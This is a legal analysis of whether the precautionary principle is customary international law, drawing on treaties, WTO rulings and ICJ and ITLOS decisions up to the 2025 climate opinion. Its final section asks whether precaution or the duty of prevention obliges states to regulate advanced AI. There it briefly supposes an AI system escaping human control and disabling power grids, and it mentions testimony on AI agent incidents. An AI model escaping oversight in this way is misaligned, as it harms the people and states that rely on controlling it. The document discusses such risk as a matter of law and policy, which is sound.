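# Whether precaution is customary international law, and what that means for AI treaties

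## What would make precaution a rule of customary international law?

The precautionary principle is the idea that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm. Ministers of the North Sea states invoked it against marine pollution in the 1980s, and governments at the 1992 UN environment conference in Rio de Janeiro adopted its best-known wording. Negotiators have since written some form of precaution into treaties on fisheries, chemicals, rivers, climate and genetically modified organisms. Lawyers still disagree about whether the principle binds states that never joined any of those treaties. That disagreement matters to anyone drafting a treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because states negotiate new duties starting from the ones they already have.

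A treaty binds only the states that join it. Customary international law consists of unwritten rules that bind states, even without a signature, because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, points out that customary duties apply to the United States whether or not it remains in the Paris Agreement, which it has again decided to leave. According to *State Positions Within the ICJ Advisory Proceedings* (2025), a review by the legal research centre ICLRC, governments are interested in custom partly because it might demand more of them than the climate treaties do.

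### The test for custom

The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts charged with codifying international law, restated the test for a customary rule in its 2018 *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*. The test requires both a general state practice, meaning what states do and officially say, and opinio juris, meaning states' acceptance that the law requires the practice. Governments nearly always receive visiting heads of state with ceremony, but this does not create a customary rule because they do it out of courtesy. Nor do states create one by voting for a declaration and then ignoring it.

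Custom binds all states, with two exceptions. Some customary rules apply only among a limited group of states, often those of one region. And a "persistent objector", a state that objected to a rule while it was still forming, is exempt for as long as it maintains the objection. The state must object clearly and make its objection known to other states. Objecting only after the rule has formed does not exempt a state.

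A treaty clause may write down an existing customary rule, settle the shape of an emerging one, or start a practice that states outside the treaty come to accept as law. However, the Commission warned that the appearance of a rule in many treaties does not necessarily show that it is custom.

The leading case is *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969). Denmark and the Netherlands argued that West Germany had to accept the equidistance method of dividing the seabed, which came from a 1958 convention that West Germany had signed but never ratified. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, disagreed. It held that a treaty provision can become custom only if it has a "fundamentally norm-creating character", so that it could serve as the basis of a general rule. State practice, including that of the states whose interests the rule specially affects, must also be "extensive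 and virtually uniform". The court doubted that equidistance met the first requirement, because the convention made it secondary to agreement between neighbours, attached an unclear exception for "special circumstances", and allowed states to opt out by reservation. The court also gave little weight to states that used equidistance because the convention obliged them to, since their conduct did not show a belief that the law required it of all states.

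### Rio Principle 15 and the three versions of precaution

The usual candidate for a customary rule is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. It first provides that "the precautionary approach shall be widely applied by States according to their capabilities". Its operative rule is that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty ..." for delaying "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". The declaration is not itself binding, so its words could bind states generally only through custom or another source of law.

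Principle 15 covers threats of "serious or irreversible" damage, so serious damage counts even if someone could eventually repair it, and irreversible damage counts without separate proof that it is serious. The principle does not specify how much evidence establishes a threat. Full certainty is unnecessary and a hunch is presumably too little, but it sets no standard between them. Some treaties are clearer. The 1992 OSPAR Convention, which protects the north-east Atlantic, applies where there are "reasonable grounds for concern", and it does not require the feared damage to be serious or irreversible.

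"Cost-effective" limits the measures a state must consider. On an ordinary reading, it means the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection, but it does not set that level. A reluctant government can so use scientific doubt about a danger to argue that no measure against it is cost-effective.

"According to their capabilities" means that a rich state with many laboratories owes more than a poor one with few. This makes it harder to tell whether practice is uniform, since states may act differently because their resources differ. That difficulty does not by itself rule out customary status, because the standard of due diligence (explained below) also varies with a state's capabilities and is part of customary law.

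Treaties contain at least three rules called precaution, so claiming that "precaution is custom" means little without specifying which rule is meant.

The permissive version allows a state to act before the evidence is complete. Under the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety (2000), which covers trade in living modified organisms, a country may refuse an import even if the science is unsettled. If the exporting country asks, the importing country must review its refusal in light of new evidence. The mandatory version requires states to act. Parties to the 1992 Helsinki Convention on the Baltic Sea "shall apply the precautionary principle", and the 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement requires states to be more cautious when their information is poor.

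The strongest version of precaution reverses the burden of proof, so that whoever proposes a risky activity must show that it is safe. The rules on dumping waste at sea illustrate the change. The 1972 convention listed the materials that nobody could dump, so anything else could in principle be dumped. Its 1996 protocol prohibits dumping anything that is not on a list of permitted materials.

Principle 15 does not fit neatly into any of these. It removes uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, which is more than a permission, but a government could respect it and still do nothing for some other reason. The United States (2024) emphasized this in written comments to the ICJ, arguing that most versions of precaution exclude uncertainty as a ground for inaction without creating a positive duty to act.

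The effect of a customary rule would depend on the version of precaution it adopted. A permissive rule would add little, since most governments may already restrict dangerous activities on their own territory unless a treaty prevents it. It would be useful mainly as a defence, for instance when a trading partner complains of an import ban. Only a mandatory rule, or one that reversed the burden of proof, could oblige an unwilling state to restrain an activity, and proof of custom is hardest to find for these two versions.

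### Prevention, due diligence and where precaution begins

The duty to prevent significant harm is related to precaution, but it is older and its status is much more secure. It obliges a state to keep activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant environmental harm to other states or to areas beyond national control. In a joint statement to the ICJ, the Nordic countries (2024) traced the duty through the court's decisions, from the 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, on a state's duty not to let others use its territory to injure foreign states, to the 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. An advisory opinion is a court's authoritative but non-binding answer to a legal question.

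The standard for this duty is due diligence. A state must use the means reasonably available to it, but it need not succeed. As Mayer explains, lawyers call this an obligation of conduct, as opposed to an obligation of result, and it is no less binding. A government that regulated a chemical plant competently and enforced its rules has not broken the duty merely because the plant leaked, but a government that had the power to inspect the plant and never used it may well have broken it.

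Prevention and precaution are usually distinguished by how much is known about the risk. In *The principles of prevention and precaution in international law*, the legal scholar Nicolas de Sadeleer writes that prevention deals with risks that experts can assess and calculate, whereas precaution starts when a risk is suspected but the causal link cannot yet be proved. On the American view, any customary duty of prevention applies only once a state is generally aware of the harm or the risk of it. A separate rule of precaution would therefore apply earlier, when the warning signs are real but disputed.

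In practice, prevention and precaution overlap, because a diligent government investigates a plausible danger before it has proof. The Nordic countries denied that precaution is a customary rule separate from prevention, but accepted that precautionary measures might in some circumstances form "an integral part of the general due diligence expected of States". If that is right, precaution can bind a state as part of its duty of prevention, even if it does not itself meet the test for custom. Foster, in *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, finds a similar use of precaution in the ICJ's 2025 climate opinion.

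### The dispute over customary status

The case that precaution is custom starts with the number of treaties that include it. De Sadeleer counts some 60 multilateral treaties, in fields from air pollution to waste. Owen McIntyre and Thomas Mosedale argued in 1997 that precaution had already become custom. Philippe Sands, Jacqueline Peel and their co-authors are more guarded, writing in a standard textbook on international environmental law that support is broad enough for a good argument that precaution is custom. Wollensak, in *The Precautionary Principle/Approach and the United Nations Convention*, relies on the same textbook for the view that the definition in Principle 15 is broadly accepted.

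Arie Trouwborst has gone furthest in applying the test for custom. He compared the conduct and statements of states with the accepted standards for practice and opinio juris, and concluded that the core of the principle had become general international law. Much of his argument depends on what counts as the core. He finds three elements common to the differing texts: a threat of environmental harm, scientific uncertainty, and action despite the uncertainty. If those elements are the rule, the treaties differ only in detail. De Sadeleer concludes more cautiously that precaution may have become custom "at least at the regional level". That would make it binding among, say, European states without changing the obligations of states elsewhere.

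The United States argued that the treaty clauses differ so much that precaution has no single meaning and so cannot be a rule of custom. It found that only "a few" clauses oblige states to act, while others permit action and others use the negative wording of Principle 15. The required action ranges from using the best available technology to reversing the burden of proof. Some clauses address each state separately, and others address only the parties acting together. Daniel Bodansky, an American scholar of environmental law, had raised a related objection in the early 1990s, that the principle is too vague to regulate behaviour because it does not specify how much caution a state should take.

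Neither side's best argument fully answers the other's. Differences in wording do not rule out a shared core, and the duty of prevention shows that a customary rule can be quite vague. But the core that Trouwborst identifies requires little. "Action despite uncertainty" could mean a ban or a research programme, and it is compatible with a rule that merely permits states to act. The more a scholar trims the rule to make state practice look uniform, the less the rule requires. The number of treaties is impressive, but it faces the difficulty raised in *North Sea Continental Shelf* that a state taking precautions because a treaty obliges it to has not shown that it would feel bound without the treaty.

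The World Trade Organization (WTO) has twice had the chance to decide whether precaution is customary law, and both times it did not. In *EC-Hormones* (1998), the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The European Communities, forerunner of the European Union, argued that precaution was already customary law, or at least a general principle of law, which is a source of law separate from treaties and custom. The WTO's Appellate Body thought it "unnecessary, and probably imprudent" to decide. It did find precaution reflected in a clause of the WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which permits provisional measures when evidence is insufficient, provided the state uses the available information, seeks more and reviews the measure. But the principle could not override the agreement's requirement of a risk assessment,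 and the European Communities lost. On de Sadeleer's reading, customary status would not have changed the result.

Eight years later, in *EC-Biotech* (2006), a WTO panel considered European delays in approving genetically modified products. The Europeans again relied on precaution, and the United States "strongly" disputed that it had become a rule of international law. The panel observed that precaution's legal status "remains unsettled". These trade tribunals avoided a question they did not need to answer, so their rulings are poor evidence against customary status. But the rulings do show that the treaties of the 1990s had not ended the argument by 2006.

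### What states told the ICJ in 2024

The ICJ's climate proceedings produced new evidence of opinio juris. IISD's *Summary report, 2–13 December 2024* (2024) records oral statements by 96 states and 11 international organisations. Courts infer what states accept as law from official legal positions like these, even if each government is also trying to win its case.

The United States gave the firmest denial, writing that precaution is neither custom nor a general principle of law, and that outside the treaties there is "little State practice or opinio juris" to support it. To back its position, it cited the Nordic statement and a submission from Kuwait that described the customary status of precaution as unclear. The United States was replying to other governments' written statements, which suggests that some had taken the opposite view, but it named none of them on this point.

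The examples cited of states relying on precaution come mainly from older disputes. New Zealand invoked the principle before the ICJ in 1995 against French nuclear tests. Hungary invoked it against Slovakia in their dispute over dams on the Danube, arguing that precaution had developed the duty not to damage a neighbour's territory into a duty of prevention owed to all states. Australia raised it against Japanese whaling. In each case a government treated precaution as law, but three litigants over some two decades fall far short of extensive and virtually uniform practice.

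Vanuatu (2024), which initiated the request for the opinion, organised its arguments from general international law under headings such as due diligence, prevention and the duty to co-operate (the customary duty to work with other states in good faith to protect the environment), but gave precaution no heading of its own. This is not evidence that Vanuatu doubts the principle. It argued that the science of climate change was settled for all relevant purposes, and a state taking that position has little need for a rule about uncertainty.

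The Nordic statement is the most telling of those on record. All five countries belong to the OSPAR Convention, which obliges them to apply the precautionary principle in the north-east Atlantic, yet they told the court that no separate customary rule exists. Their position illustrates why treaty membership cannot substitute for opinio juris.

If a customary rule of precaution does form, the United States can claim to be a persistent objector, because it has repeatedly and clearly denied that such a rule exists since at least the biotech dispute. The Nordic countries and Kuwait would find that claim harder to make based on their 2024 statements alone, since they gave their view of existing law and did not refuse to be bound by a future rule.

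## What have international courts decided about precaution?

The ICJ and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), which hears disputes under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, have together addressed precaution in two major disputes and three advisory opinions since 1999. Neither has declared it a separate customary rule, but both now treat it as part of due diligence. A state that ignores a plausible risk of harm can therefore break the law even if no separate rule of precaution binds it.

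### Southern Bluefin Tuna (1999)

The *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, concerned an experimental fishing programme that Japan ran in 1998 and 1999. Australia, Japan and New Zealand managed the species under a 1993 treaty, through a commission in which they agreed national quotas. Australia and New Zealand had not agreed to the programme. No party disputed that the stock was at its lowest level in history. Japan argued that it needed the programme to estimate how well the stock could recover, and that the extra catch posed no further threat. Australia and New Zealand replied that the programme could endanger the stock's existence.

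Australia and New Zealand took the dispute to arbitration. While the arbitrators were being appointed, the two states asked ITLOS for provisional measures, which are temporary binding orders that a court can make before a final decision. They wanted ITLOS to stop the experimental fishing, deduct the experimental catch from Japan's quota, and order all three states to "act consistently with the precautionary principle".

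ITLOS accepted that it could not "conclusively assess" the scientific evidence, but found urgent measures necessary anyway. It said the parties should "act with prudence and caution" to prevent serious harm to the stock. By 18 votes to 4, it held the three states to their last agreed annual quotas of 6,065 tonnes for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand. By 20 votes to 2, it barred experimental catches unless the other parties agreed or the fish counted against the quota.

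The order bound all three states but did not include the measure on the precautionary principle that Australia and New Zealand had requested. The word "precautionary" appears in the order only where the tribunal recites those two states' claims and requests.

In *Separate Opinion of Judge Treves*, Tullio Treves, one of the judges, explained how the tribunal could act on precaution without ruling on its legal status. He thought the stock was unlikely to collapse in the months before the arbitrators could act, so the matter was urgent only if the tribunal took a precautionary view of each further step in the decline. He regretted that the tribunal did not make this explicit in its order. But he saw no need to decide whether customary law required such a view. He argued that caution is inherent in provisional measures because their purpose is to keep the facts from changing before the final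 decision.

On this reasoning, the order is weak evidence of a customary rule, because a court can use its own procedural powers to keep a situation unchanged without finding that states have a general duty to take precautions.

In August 2000 the arbitrators held that they lacked jurisdiction, because the 1993 treaty excluded such disputes from the Law of the Sea Convention's compulsory procedures, and they revoked the ITLOS order. They therefore did not decide whether Japan's programme was lawful or whether precaution had any bearing on its lawfulness.

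### Pulp Mills (2010)

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) first ruled on how precaution affects a lawsuit in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river that separates it from Argentina. Only one was built, and it began operating in 2007. A 1975 treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, required each country to inform a joint river commission of such plans and to protect the river from pollution. Argentina asked the court to find that Uruguay had violated the treaty and order it to restore the earlier situation and pay compensation.

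Argentina also argued that the treaty's precautionary approach reversed the burden of proof, so Uruguay had to show that the mill was safe. New Zealand had made a similar argument about French nuclear tests in 1995. The ICJ rejected Argentina's argument. It held that the party asserting a fact must prove it, although the other side should co-operate by producing any evidence it has. The court said that a precautionary approach "may be relevant in the interpretation and application" of the 1975 treaty, but that it did not follow that the approach "operates as a reversal of the burden of proof".

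Of the decisions discussed here, only this one directly addressed the strongest version of precaution, and the court rejected that version. The ruling is narrow, though. As the International Court of Justice explained in its summary of the judgment, it had jurisdiction only over breaches of the 1975 treaty, and could use other international law only to interpret that treaty. It therefore did not need to decide whether precaution was customary law, and did not do so. It also did not rule out a treaty that expressly reverses the burden of proof. Uruguay had objected to reversing the burden because the 1975 treaty contained no such clause.

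The court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations by issuing the first environmental authorisations without informing the river commission, but it found no breach of Uruguay's substantive obligations to protect the river. The judgment binds only Argentina and Uruguay, and the mill stayed open.

The burden of proof contributed much to that second result. Al-Khasawneh and Simma (2010), in *Joint dissenting opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma*, objected that the court had required Argentina to substantiate claims that the judges could not fully understand without experts, yet had appointed none. They thought the treaty allowed the court to assess risks in advance instead of looking for damage already done. Their complaint concerned the court's methods more than the status of precaution, but the two are connected because scientific uncertainty favours the state creating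 the risk when the claimant has to prove its case in the ordinary way.

In the same judgment, the court went further on environmental impact assessment. It found that states had accepted the practice so widely that general international law could now be said to require it where a proposed industrial activity may do significant harm across a border. A state that skips the assessment has not exercised due diligence. The court added that general international law does not specify what an assessment must contain. Even so, the duty gives advocates of precaution part of what they want, because a state has to investigate a risk before anyone knows whether harm will follow.

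Judge Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade (2010), in *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade*, agreed with the outcome but objected to the court's reticence about the precautionary principle, which both countries had invoked. He could not understand why the court had "so much precaution with the precautionary principle". He noted that it had already passed up a chance to address the principle in 1997, in the dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over the Danube dams.

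Cançado Trindade argued that asking whether precaution has become custom "simply misses the point". He regarded it as a general principle of international environmental law, which judges can apply without proof of state practice and opinio juris. This approach would be the easiest way to avoid the test for custom, but the majority did not adopt it in 2010, nor did the ICJ in 2025.

### The seabed mining opinion (2011)

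The most quoted judicial statements on precaution come from *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. "The Area" is the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, where a company can mine only if a state sponsors it. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates the mining, had asked what a sponsoring state must do and when it is liable. The chamber made three separate findings on precaution, which writers sometimes treat as one.

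The chamber began with the Authority's regulations on prospecting and exploration for two types of mineral deposit. These require sponsoring states to apply the precautionary approach "as reflected in Principle 15" of the Rio Declaration. The chamber held that the regulations turn a non-binding statement into "a binding obligation". This obligation comes from the regulations, so it covers only the activities they cover. It is also subject to the limits in Principle 15, including the reference to states' capabilities. The chamber concluded that the requirements may be stricter for developed states, and that they depend on the scientific knowledge and technical capability a state actually has.

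The chamber then found that precaution is "an integral part of the general obligation of due diligence" of sponsoring states, even where the regulations do not apply. When the evidence about an activity's effects is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks", a state that disregards those risks fails to meet this obligation. This finding is broader than the one on the regulations, because it does not depend on a clause that mentions precaution and the chamber did not confine it to serious or irreversible damage. But the due diligence obligation was still a treaty duty, owed under the Law of the Sea Convention by states that sponsor mining.

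Finally, the chamber observed that a growing number of treaties and other instruments include the precautionary approach, and that this "has initiated a trend towards making this approach part of customary international law". It considered that the regulations reinforced the trend, as did the ICJ's remark in *Pulp Mills* that precaution may be relevant to interpretation. The chamber did not find that precaution had already become custom. It relied on the number of instruments and did not examine what states do, or accept as law, outside them, which the test for custom requires. Those who cite the 2011 opinion as proof that precaution is customary are relying on this finding, the only one of the three that imposes no obligation.

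The chamber also read earlier cases rather generously. It described the link between precaution and due diligence as "implicit" in the tuna order, although ITLOS had not mentioned due diligence there and Treves had offered a different explanation. It suggested reading the remark in *Pulp Mills* in light of the rule that a court interpreting a treaty takes account of "any relevant rules of international law" that apply between the parties. If the ICJ had that in mind, precaution was already a rule of some kind in 2010. But the ICJ had not said why precaution was relevant, so the passage is not strong evidence of this.

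### The climate opinions (2024 and 2025)

A commission of small island states later asked ITLOS what the Law of the Sea Convention requires of its parties on climate change. In its advisory opinion of May 2024, the tribunal extended the due diligence finding of 2011 from seabed mining to greenhouse gases that pollute the sea. The Convention does not mention precaution, but the tribunal considered it implicit in the definition of pollution, which includes substances that are likely to cause harm as well as those that already have. States must therefore apply the precautionary approach when they regulate these emissions and the science is uncertain. They fail to exercise due diligence if they disregard or do not adequately account for the risks of activities under their control. The tribunal was interpreting a treaty and did not declare precaution to be customary law.

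In *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) answered a wider question from the UN General Assembly about what international law as a whole requires of states to protect the climate system, and what follows if they fail. The opinion is advisory, but the judges adopted it unanimously, with twelve separate opinions attached. UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025* notes that only five of the court's 29 advisory opinions have been unanimous.

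The court referred to precaution at several points in its reasoning. It began by identifying the law most directly relevant to climate change, including the customary duties to prevent significant harm and to co-operate. It listed precaution separately, with sustainable development and equity, as one of the "guiding principles". A guiding principle affects how other rules are interpreted and applied but does not create a separate obligation.

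The International Court of Justice discussed precaution only very briefly at this point, quoting Principle 15 and noting that the climate treaties call for the same kind of measures. It did not review state practice or opinio juris on precaution. For the duty to co-operate, by contrast, it cited declarations, treaties and "the related practice of States", and concluded that the rule's "customary character has been established".

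In its section on the climate treaties, the ICJ observed that they incorporate precaution and said it would take this into account when interpreting the parties' obligations. It also said that due diligence under the customary duty of prevention includes taking "appropriate and, if necessary, precautionary measures", assessing risks and, as appropriate, notifying and consulting other states. The standard rises with the probability and seriousness of the possible harm, and for the climate system the court called it "stringent". The court then quoted Principle 15 again and adopted the 2011 finding that a state does not meet its obligation of due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of potential risks. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, singles out this passage as significant.

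The 2011 wording described the treaty duties of states that sponsor seabed mining, but in 2025 the ICJ used it to describe a customary duty that binds every state.

Judge Hilary Charlesworth wrote separately to emphasise and clarify the role of precaution and, according to a University of Auckland commentary, linked it to environmental impact assessment. States must carry out an assessment only where there is a risk of significant harm, so if precaution helps determine when such a risk exists, they would have to start investigating on weaker evidence.

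The ICJ answered the General Assembly's question without relying on a customary rule of precaution, but it did not reject one. The court recalled that the guiding principles "do not constitute standalone obligations within the climate change treaty framework". This statement concerns only the climate treaties, so it would be misleading to quote its first five words as a ruling that no customary rule exists. The absence of precaution from the court's list of customary duties is stronger evidence against a customary rule, but it is still inconclusive, because the court said that its list covered only the most directly relevant law and was without prejudice to other rules.

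### Did the 2025 opinion make precaution custom in substance?

There is a serious argument that it no longer matters whether precaution itself is called customary law. The duty of prevention is customary and binds all states, and precaution is an integral part of the diligence it requires. A state that disregards a plausible but unproven risk therefore violates customary law, which is the result that advocates of a customary precautionary principle wanted. Calling precaution a "guiding principle" does not rule out customary status either, since the ICJ described the duty to co-operate as both a customary rule and a guiding principle.

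The argument is at least right that, after 2025, it is hard for a government to maintain that customary law lets it ignore a credible warning until the science is settled. The American position that any duty of prevention begins only when a state is generally aware of the harm or the risk is also harder to defend, at least if awareness means more than knowing of plausible indications. A state that has always objected to precaution as a separate rule gains little from that objection if precaution binds it as part of the duty of prevention, because it would have to show that it had also objected, in time, to that duty or to this part of it.

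Beyond the minimum, the argument is overstated. Precaution as part of the duty of prevention applies only where that duty does. The duty arises only where there is a risk of significant harm to other states' environments or to areas or systems that states share. Principle 15 has no such cross-border condition, so a separate customary rule based on it could also cover damage that stays within one country.

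The required conduct also differs, because due diligence depends on what is reasonable for a particular state in its circumstances. A government that investigates a plausible risk and then adopts modest safeguards may well have done enough, even if a stricter precautionary rule would have required it to halt the activity. The 2025 opinion does not reverse the burden of proof, and the court cited the paragraph of *Pulp Mills* in which it had declined to do so.

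The ICJ also never applied the test for custom to precaution. Its solution closely resembles the Nordic countries' 2024 position, so it would be odd to read the opinion as establishing the separate rule that those states had denied.

The better view is that a limited form of precaution now binds all states through the duty of prevention, while it remains unsettled whether Principle 15 is customary law as an independent rule. Nobody yet knows how demanding the limited form is. The ICJ considered the risk to the climate "indisputably established", so it did not have to decide how much evidence makes a disputed risk plausible. No court in these five decisions found that a state had broken the law by ignoring an uncertain danger.

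## Does precaution already oblige states to act on advanced AI?

No court has decided whether precaution applies to AI. Every ruling that links precaution to due diligence concerns the environment, whereas an AI system that escaped human control might kill people or disable power grids without harming the environment. States are therefore obliged to take precautions over advanced AI only if an existing duty covers such harms. One argument relies on the right to life and would oblige states to regulate AI to guard against human extinction. Another would extend the duty to prevent significant harm so that it covers AI. This second argument is stronger, but it would require much less of governments.

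### The argument from extinction risk

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They reason that precaution is a general principle of law, that it extends beyond the environment, and that the risk of extinction is serious enough to trigger it. They argue that the right to life turns this principle into a duty to regulate, even where private companies develop the technology.

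Even a general principle needs recognition from states, but the authorities that Druzin and colleagues cite mostly support a principle of environmental law or an emerging customary rule. They rely on environmental treaties, on scholars who consider precaution customary, and on the 2011 seabed opinion's remark about a trend towards custom. They also note that many national legal systems have adopted precaution, which is a common way to begin proving a general principle, but they do not build their case on it. The ICJ's label of "guiding principle" does not supply the missing evidence of recognition.

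The argument for extending precaution from the environment to AI is weaker still. In support, Druzin and colleagues point to treaties on hazardous chemicals and modified organisms, and to the WTO's food safety rules, all of which protect human health. An EU court has also treated precaution as a general principle of EU law that covers public health and consumer safety. Druzin and colleagues add that the Rio Declaration places human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development", so precaution was always partly meant to protect people.

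They acknowledge in a footnote that Trouwborst disagrees. He made the fullest case that precaution is custom, but he wrote in 2007 that its reach in general international law "is restricted to the environment". The wording of the main texts supports him. Principle 15 concerns measures "to prevent environmental degradation", and the ICJ relied on it in an opinion about the climate. In the hormones case, the WTO's Appellate Body remarked that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation".

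The health treaties do not overcome this objection. They deal with substances and organisms that reach people through food, air or water, and they bind only their parties. The human-centred purpose of the Rio Declaration explains why governments wanted the rule, but it does not extend the rule to everything that endangers people, which would include road traffic.

If precaution did apply, extinction would plainly count as irreversible damage. It is harder to say whether a sufficient threat exists. Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists disagree about whether the danger is real, and they infer a threat from the number of leading researchers who are alarmed. They compare AI to climate change in 1991, when Vanuatu's ambassador told negotiators that small islands could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The comparison is a good argument for acting early,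 but expert alarm is only indirect evidence of what AI systems do, and better evidence now exists.

### The cost-benefit objection

Some critics would reject precaution for AI even if the law allowed it. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that governments should postpone regulation until they know more, because AI's benefits are certain and substantial while experts do not agree that it poses an existential risk. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warn that precaution based on exaggerated fears would slow growth and adoption. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues more narrowly that risk rules designed for older "big data" systems are poorly suited to generative models, and recommends rules for specific applications instead.

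Druzin and colleagues reply that Principle 15 calls for cost-effective measures but does not require them to pass a cost-benefit test. They also cite Cass Sunstein in support, though his book *Laws of Fear* (2005) is a standard source for critics of precaution. Sunstein considers the strong version of the principle paralysing, because regulating and failing to regulate both carry risks. But for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, he proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", with a large margin of safety achieved by the least costly means.

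The reply is effective against McGinnis's case for delay, because Principle 15 rules out waiting for better knowledge as an excuse. It is less effective against objections to the burdens of particular measures. Requiring a developer to report its safety tests imposes little burden, while halting development could delay medical advances that would save lives. Sunstein was writing about good policy, so his exception does not show that states accept any such duty as law.

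### The right to life

Few international tribunals could hear a claim that a state had failed to take precautions over AI. Druzin and colleagues therefore turn to human rights law, where courts and monitoring bodies already hear complaints. That law binds states but not companies, so the ban on arbitrary killing would cover only AI that governments develop or use. Druzin and colleagues rely instead on the state's duty to protect life from threats, including those from private companies.

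The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said in 2019 that states must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life. A state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes, requiring governments to regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities. Druzin and colleagues infer that governments must assess the risks of AI, regulate its developers, and investigate and prosecute those responsible when an AI system attacks people.

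The right-to-life argument is the most persuasive part of Druzin and colleagues' case, largely because it doesn't need a general principle of precaution. If a threat to life is foreseeable, the treaty itself requires a response. The difficulty is showing that the threat is foreseeable. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to life. Druzin and colleagues answer that *Osman* concerned the protection of particular individuals, and that the cases on dangerous activities are broader. That is fair, but the cases on dangerous activities involved familiar hazards.

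Their other authorities are also less helpful than they appear. The Human Rights Committee expressly endorsed the precautionary approach only for environmental threats. The authors cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) to show that a threat need not be imminent. In that case, the Committee considered the danger that rising seas would pose to Torres Strait islanders in 10 to 15 years, but it found no violation of the right to life, partly because that period left Australia time to act.

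Human rights treaties also mainly protect people within a state's own territory or jurisdiction. Druzin and colleagues reply that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in 2017 that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities on its territory. That opinion concerned the environment. The European Court of Human Rights declined to take a similar step in 2024, when it rejected a climate case that young Portuguese applicants had brought against 32 states besides their own. The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, has long denied that the Covenant protects people outside its territory. This limit matters less for extinction, which would also kill the host state's own residents, than for a smaller disaster, such as an AI system disabling hospitals in a neighbouring country.

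### The duty not to harm other states

A state's duties to its neighbours are older than environmental law and do not depend on human rights treaties. In 1946, British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, killing more than 40 sailors. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The court said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

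*'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) applies both the *Corfu Channel* duty and the customary duty to prevent significant cross-border harm to AI. The *Corfu Channel* duty has no minimum level of harm, but it covers only acts contrary to another state's rights that the host state knows or has reason to know about. The duty to prevent harm also covers lawful activities, and a risk of significant harm is enough to trigger it. According to the International Law Commission, that includes a low probability of disastrous harm. The Commission also expects governments to keep up with scientific developments, so a state cannot escape the duty by remaining ignorant.

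The chief obstacle to applying the duty of prevention to AI is the kind of harm involved. The Commission's 2001 articles on prevention cover only physical uses of territory with physical effects across a border. A data centre is a physical use of territory, but the harm might cross the border as code. Coco and Dias argue that state practice already extends the duty to some non-physical harm, such as anxiety about possible nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people. These examples are not very similar to harm caused by software. The duty would more easily cover an AI system that shut down a neighbour's power grid, because the effects would be physical, than one that stole data or spread disinformation.

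State practice on cyber operations is more relevant, but it is divided. Coco and Dias note that Finland, France and the Netherlands have all described due diligence in cyberspace as an obligation. But UN expert groups have listed a similar commitment among their voluntary norms of state behaviour, which suggests that other governments do not yet accept it as law.

Coco and Dias find the knowledge requirement easy to satisfy. AI is known to fail in situations it wasn't trained for, so they think a state should expect harm when someone uses it in such situations. That reasoning seems too broad to support a claim about a particular training run, since nearly every technology can fail. Specific warnings are better evidence of knowledge. On 30 September 2026, for example, Chris Painter briefed a Senate subcommittee on an incident involving the AI companies OpenAI and Hugging Face, and on similar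 risks across the industry (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). After such a hearing, the US government could hardly claim not to know about those risks.

### A comparison with solar radiation modification

Lawyers face a similar problem with solar radiation modification, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight into space, for instance by spraying aerosols into the stratosphere. No state has deployed it and no specific treaty governs it, but one state could begin alone and affect everyone. It might disrupt monsoons, and stopping it abruptly would make temperatures rise rapidly.

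Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, describes three ways to read the duty of prevention for such a technology. On the strictest reading, states may not deploy it unless they can exclude significant cross-border harm. A middle reading permits it with safeguards, such as transparency and an environmental impact assessment. The most lenient reading allows it as long as states try to limit its side effects. Sulyok finds the last hard to defend, because the duty covers the risk of harm as well as harm that has already happened.

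The middle reading suits AI best. Scientists can model how aerosols would change rainfall, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has high confidence that ending the cooling suddenly would cause harm. Nobody has comparable models of how a training run might lead to a loss of control, so the case for a ban under existing law is weaker for AI. Sulyok cites the EU's AI Act, which prohibits certain uses of AI, as a precedent for the strict reading. But the bans EU members chose for themselves don't show what custom requires of every state.

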